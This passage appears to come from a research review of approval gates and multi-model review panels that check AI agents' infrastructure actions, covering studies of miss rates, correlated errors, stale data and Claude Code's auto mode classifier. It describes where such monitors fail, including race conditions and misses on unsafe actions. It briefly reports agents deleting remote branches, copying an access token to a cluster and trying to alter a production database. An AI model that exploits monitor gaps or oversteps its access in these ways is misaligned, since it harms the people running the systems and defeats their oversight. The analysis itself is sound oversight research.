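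One dissenting proposal beside the agent's own may therefore help a reviewer more than five different ones. However, every participant saw reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reasons helped. An earlier study, *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), found that second opinions changed how much people relied on an AI's recommendation, depending on how often those opinions agreed with it. The level of agreement had no significant effect on whether that reliance was appropriate.

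Reviewers may do better with a specific question than with two whole arguments. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) used up to 3,408 conference papers to test which parts of a judgment most need a person. AI models assessed each paper on ten aspects, and a statistical model predicted the paper's overall review score from those assessments and a few human ones. Human assessments of three well-chosen aspects predicted the score almost as well as human assessments of all ten. The best aspects to choose were those that mattered to the overall score and where the human assessment was hard to predict from the AI's. Choosing aspects by disagreement alone did substantially worse.

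Peer review is very different from approving commands, and the human judgments came from existing reviews, but the principle still applies. For the backup volume, the gate's question to the reviewer should be whether another copy of the restore points exists, even if the models disagree mainly about how many days of old files to keep.

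## Trials of gates on agent actions

Robotics researchers tested a form of disagreement gate years before language models became agents. They used it while training a new control program, the novice, to imitate an expert that could already do the task. At each moment a rule determined which of the two would act, so when the gate blocked the novice, the expert took over.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) compared two such rules in *EnsembleDAgger*. The discrepancy rule lets the novice act if its proposed action is close to the expert's. The doubt rule uses a novice made of several neural networks with the same design, and lets it act only if their proposals vary little. EnsembleDAgger requires both:

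‖ā − a_expert‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ,

where ā and σ² are the mean and variance of the networks' proposals, and τ and χ are thresholds.

In a simulated task of balancing a pendulum, a run failed if it reached a state from which the expert could not recover. Over 30 repetitions, the doubt rule had no failures, while the discrepancy rule had some at both thresholds tried. The discrepancy rule sometimes let the novice act in states it had never learned to handle, because its action happened to match the expert's. The doubt rule was also much stricter in this test. But in a separate comparison where both rules let the novice act in the same share of states, the doubt rule still kept it closer to familiar states.

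In a second simulation, of a running robot, the novice and expert together always scored better when both conditions were required than under either rule alone. *CubeDAgger* (2025) still used the combined rule as a baseline seven years later. The equivalent for language models would be to require each model to give the same answer when asked again, and to match the other models. That would remove some lucky matches, but not errors that models repeat confidently.

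### A review panel for infrastructure changes

In He and Yu's Semantic Quorum Assurance, a panel reviews each change an agent proposes to cloud infrastructure. The agent writes the change as a contract, which for the backup volume might require that a restore point still exists afterwards. The control software keeps a signed record of the agent's evidence and links the contract to it.

The software then scores the risk and chooses reviewers, each of which combines a model with a role, such as security auditor or backup and recovery reviewer. It ranks the candidates by their authority in the field, the variety they would add and whether they fill a role with a veto. It fills the panel one reviewer at a time, each time adding the highest-ranked candidate whose failure correlation with every reviewer already chosen is below a limit. The limit is lower for riskier changes. If no panel can meet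 it, the software rejects the change or escalates it.

Each reviewer signs its vote together with codes that identify the contract, the evidence and the current version of the system. The weighted approvals must then reach the threshold without a veto, a looser rule than unanimity.

Only one component, the execution gate, can change the system. It repeats the reviewer selection itself, so a compromised coordinator can't substitute a more lenient panel. It also rejects an approval if the system's version number has changed since the vote.

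### Results on 500 synthetic changes

He and Yu tested the system on 500 invented changes to computing clusters, databases and access controls. They labelled 310 as safe, 150 as unsafe and 40 as ambiguous, and used 100 of the 500 to calibrate the reviewers. The results below cover the remaining 250 safe and 120 unsafe changes, each run five times.

| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
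|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent's model reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of one model, repeated | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel with specialist roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% is two approvals in 600 runs. He and Yu give a 95% interval of 0% to 0.8%, but the runs repeat only 120 unsafe scenarios, which come from a dozen families of templates. If repeated runs of a scenario usually give the same result, even no approvals in all 120 scenarios would only support a true rate below about 2.5%.

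The panel added a median delay of 1.45 seconds to low-risk changes, which had two reviewers, and 4.12 seconds to high-risk ones, which had seven. The reviews cost about half a cent and 8 cents respectively. Adding reviewers only when the first ones disagree could cost less. Liu's panel started with two models and grew to four only when they differed, and it needed an average of 2.1 to 3.4 model calls per exam question.

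About a third of the changes in the main results were unsafe, far more than in ordinary work. If only 10 of 10,000 changes were unsafe, a panel with the same error rates would catch nearly all of them but also block about 310 safe changes, so only 3% of the blocked changes would be unsafe.

### What produced the gain

The comparison between the two panels doesn't isolate the benefit of using different models. One panel repeated a compact model, while the mixed panel also included two frontier models from different providers, so its reviewers were probably better individually as well as more varied. He and Yu also changed one part of the full system at a time.

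| Change to the full system | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Votes not weighted by confidence | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| No vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| No diversity requirement | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |
| One compact model throughout | 21.0% | 6.8% |

Replacing the specialist roles with generic ones worsened results almost as much as using one compact model. Both kinds of error rose, so the reviewers became worse at telling safe changes from unsafe ones, not just more willing to approve. The roles also closely matched the hazards in the templates. For example, one reviewer specialized in backups and another in access permissions, and the unsafe changes included deleting the only backup and granting excessive permissions. Much of the gain may therefore come from telling reviewers what to look for, which an operator could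 also do with a single model.

Removing the diversity requirement did less harm than using generic roles or a single model, which makes that row harder to interpret. The software could probably still choose a mixed panel without the requirement.

He and Yu also simulated panels with different levels of correlation, keeping each reviewer's error rate fixed. Unsafe approvals by the mixed panel rose from 0.1% at a correlation of 0 to 0.8% at 0.5 and 8.4% at 1. For the panel of one compact model, they rose from 4.9% at a correlation of 0 to 21.0% at 1.

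The results at a correlation of 1 help separate the two explanations. Reviewers then can't correct one another's mistakes by making different ones, yet the mixed panel's unsafe approval rate was still only 8.4%, compared with 21.0% for the compact model. That difference must come from more accurate reviewers and the way the system combines their votes. The further drop to the measured 0.3% is a rough estimate of what the panel gained from its reviewers making different mistakes. A panel of copies of one frontier model in the same specialist roles would have tested this directly.

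He and Yu built the system, wrote the scenarios and decided which changes were unsafe, so an independent test could give less favourable results. The trial also provides no evidence about gates that compare separate proposals, because its reviewers all judged the same one. It did not measure how the panel responds to prompt injection.

### When the models read the same stale data

The reviewers in He and Yu's study could usually see the decisive fact, such as a record showing that a volume held the only usable backup. The main results exclude the ambiguous scenarios, which left out such facts. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, in which the data that the models read could be out of date. For example, a cached copy might still show a database change as approved after someone has withdrawn the approval.

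Two small models acted as agents, and two others, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, reviewed their proposed actions. Each action needed two approvals. One had to come from Qwen3-4B, which read data from the same upstream source as the agent. The table shows how often the 849 unsafe proposals passed, depending on which model gave the other approval and what it read.

| Other reviewer | Same source | Independent source |
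|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B again | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source for one reviewer cut unsafe approvals by 40.9 percentage points, while changing the model cut them by 11.3 points. When the agent's source was stale, two different models that both relied on it approved 81.7% of unsafe proposals. Giving one of them an independent source cut this to 7.3%. When every source was stale, they still approved 41.4%.

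Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with simple programs as reviewers, designed so that their own errors were independent. These reviewers still approved 65.9% of unsafe proposals when they shared a source, compared with 22.8% when one had an independent source. A low failure correlation measured on fresh data is therefore a poor predictor of how a panel will perform when its data are stale.

The checks also prevented much good work. The share of scenarios that ended safely with the goal met fell from 55.7% without any check to 27.5% with two different models and an independent source, largely because Phi-4-mini rejected 62.8% of acceptable proposals when it read that source. In a further test on financial tables, Phi-4-mini rejected every answer and the independent source gave no benefit. Fresh data can help only if the reviewing model can interpret them, and larger models may do better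 at this.

The agents still needed a gate after receiving fresh data from the independent source. Given one chance to reconsider, they again made an unsafe proposal in 69.8% of 192 cases where their first proposal had been unsafe.

Zheng and colleagues also ran actions on a working database, with 216 trials of each check.

| Check | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 79.2% |
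| Two models, same cached data | 9.3% | 48.6% |
| Two models, one reading the database directly | 5.6% | 40.7% |
| Database tests every condition as it makes the change | 0% | 81.0% |

The difference between the two panels was not statistically significant. All 12 unsafe actions that passed the panel with direct access did so because another program changed the database after the models had read it but before the action ran. The researchers forced this timing in 36 trials, so the result shows that such failures can happen but not how often they would happen in practice. The models' review took a median of about 6 seconds on a laptop, including loading time, which leaves plenty of time for such a change.

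He and Yu's version number closes this gap only for changes that the control software records. Testing the conditions in the same database transaction as the change closes it completely and takes milliseconds. Where the database can test every condition that matters, a panel adds delay and false alarms without making the action safer. A panel is more useful for conditions that can't be written as database rules.

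### Reliability figures that assume independent errors

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger claim. It describes a system that divides a task into small actions, gives each action to five models and groups answers with similar meanings. If at least 60% of the answers fall into one group, the system selects an answer from that group. Otherwise it adds models, up to 13. The paper reports that this cut errors from 5% of actions to 3.4 per million, the Six Sigma target for manufacturing.

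Those figures are not counts of observed errors. The paper's appendix says that they follow from the binomial formula for the chance that most of n independent models are wrong:

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2,

where p is each model's error rate and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n models. With p = 5%, this gives 1,160 errors per million for five models. For 13 it gives about one per million, so even the 3.4 is the target and not the formula's result. To support a rate of 3.4 per million by testing, the researchers would have needed about 880,000 actions without an error, and they don't report how many they ran.

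The system also usually stops after five models, so the formula for 13 doesn't describe it. If four of the first five models give the same wrong answer, the system accepts it without consulting any others. Even if errors are independent, at least four of five models are wrong on about 30 actions per million, and the system accepts the error whenever four of the wrong answers match.

Correlation makes a much larger difference. Patel and colleagues report a failure correlation of 0.08 between models from different families, well below the average of 0.47 that Liu measured. They also give an upper bound on the system's error rate when failures are correlated:

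(1 − ρ) · P + ρp.

With ρ = 0.08 and p = 5%, the bound allows about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the reported rate. The paper says the system could tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99, but that figure comes from an algebra mistake. Solving the bound correctly for 13 models gives a limit of about 0.00005.

The system also assumes that models rarely make the same mistake, but the vote failed on ambiguous tasks and on tasks that needed knowledge none of the models had. An agent that misreads `/backups/active/` faces both problems.

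### Whether agents reach agreement

Groups of agents can fail to agree even when nothing is at stake. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* with groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents. All the agents in a group ran the same model, which was one of two from the Qwen3 family. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, with a rate of 67.4% for the larger model and 15.8% for the smaller. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of 4.

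Most failures were timeouts, not agreement on an invalid number. Agents that the researchers added to disrupt the group also mainly prevented agreement. A gate that waited for such a group to agree would therefore mostly block actions that were fine. The game resembles choosing whether to prune files after 30 days or 60, where either might do but the agents have to choose the same one.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their groups of seven agents answered 70% to 90% of mathematics questions correctly even when six members were nominally malicious. But those six ran a weaker model and were often right before any discussion, so they were very unlike an attacker trying to cause harm. The researchers also used only ten questions, which they chose because strong models usually got them right and weak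 models often didn't.

### Gates in use

Some companies describe checks that combine models from different developers, but none of the accounts found gives miss and false-alarm rates from real work. In *Multi-agent quorum*, Jason describes a rule at a small company whose irreversible actions include signing contracts and releasing money from escrow. Actions above $50,000 or in certain categories need approval from two of three models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If fewer than two approve, Jason decides. Two models that make the same mistake can therefore wrongly approve an action, even if the third objects.

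Rounding can change how many approvals such a threshold requires. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) describes a policy that requires 67% of reviewers to approve. With three reviewers, that is 2.01 approvals, which the software rounds up to three, so an apparent two-thirds rule requires unanimity. In simulations, unanimity let almost no bad work through but blocked much good work.

Other products compare models without using disagreement to stop an action. Workforce0's *AI Council* has models from the same three companies plan a task, and in one mode it follows the majority and records the dissent. *The Star Chamber*, from Mozilla.ai, shows developers where models from several providers disagree about code. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes three evaluators for phone agents, built with different technology. Any one of them can fail a run over a safety violation, but they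 grade only finished runs.

The best evidence from daily use comes from Claude Code's auto mode, although it uses one company's classifier rather than a panel. Anthropic developed it after incidents in which agents deleted remote code branches, copied an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and tried to alter a production database. Besides the 17% miss rate on real cases, Anthropic measured a 5.7% miss rate on 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, according to gu-log (2026).

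An outside test gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios that varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. The tasks included cleaning up code branches and restarting services. Auto mode should have stopped 142 of the agent's 253 actions, but it missed 115 of those (81.0%). It also stopped 22 of the 111 acceptable actions (19.8%). A Claude model labelled the actions and people checked the labels, so some labels may still be wrong.

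The classifier was not run on 93 of the 253 actions, because earlier stages of auto mode had already allowed them. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses were among those 93. A panel of models in the classifier's place would have missed the same 51, however different the models' errors were.

Records from ordinary use don't establish how accurate the check is. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer reports that about 10% of its session transcripts included a refusal, but the figure doesn't show how many refusals were justified or how many harmful actions went ahead.
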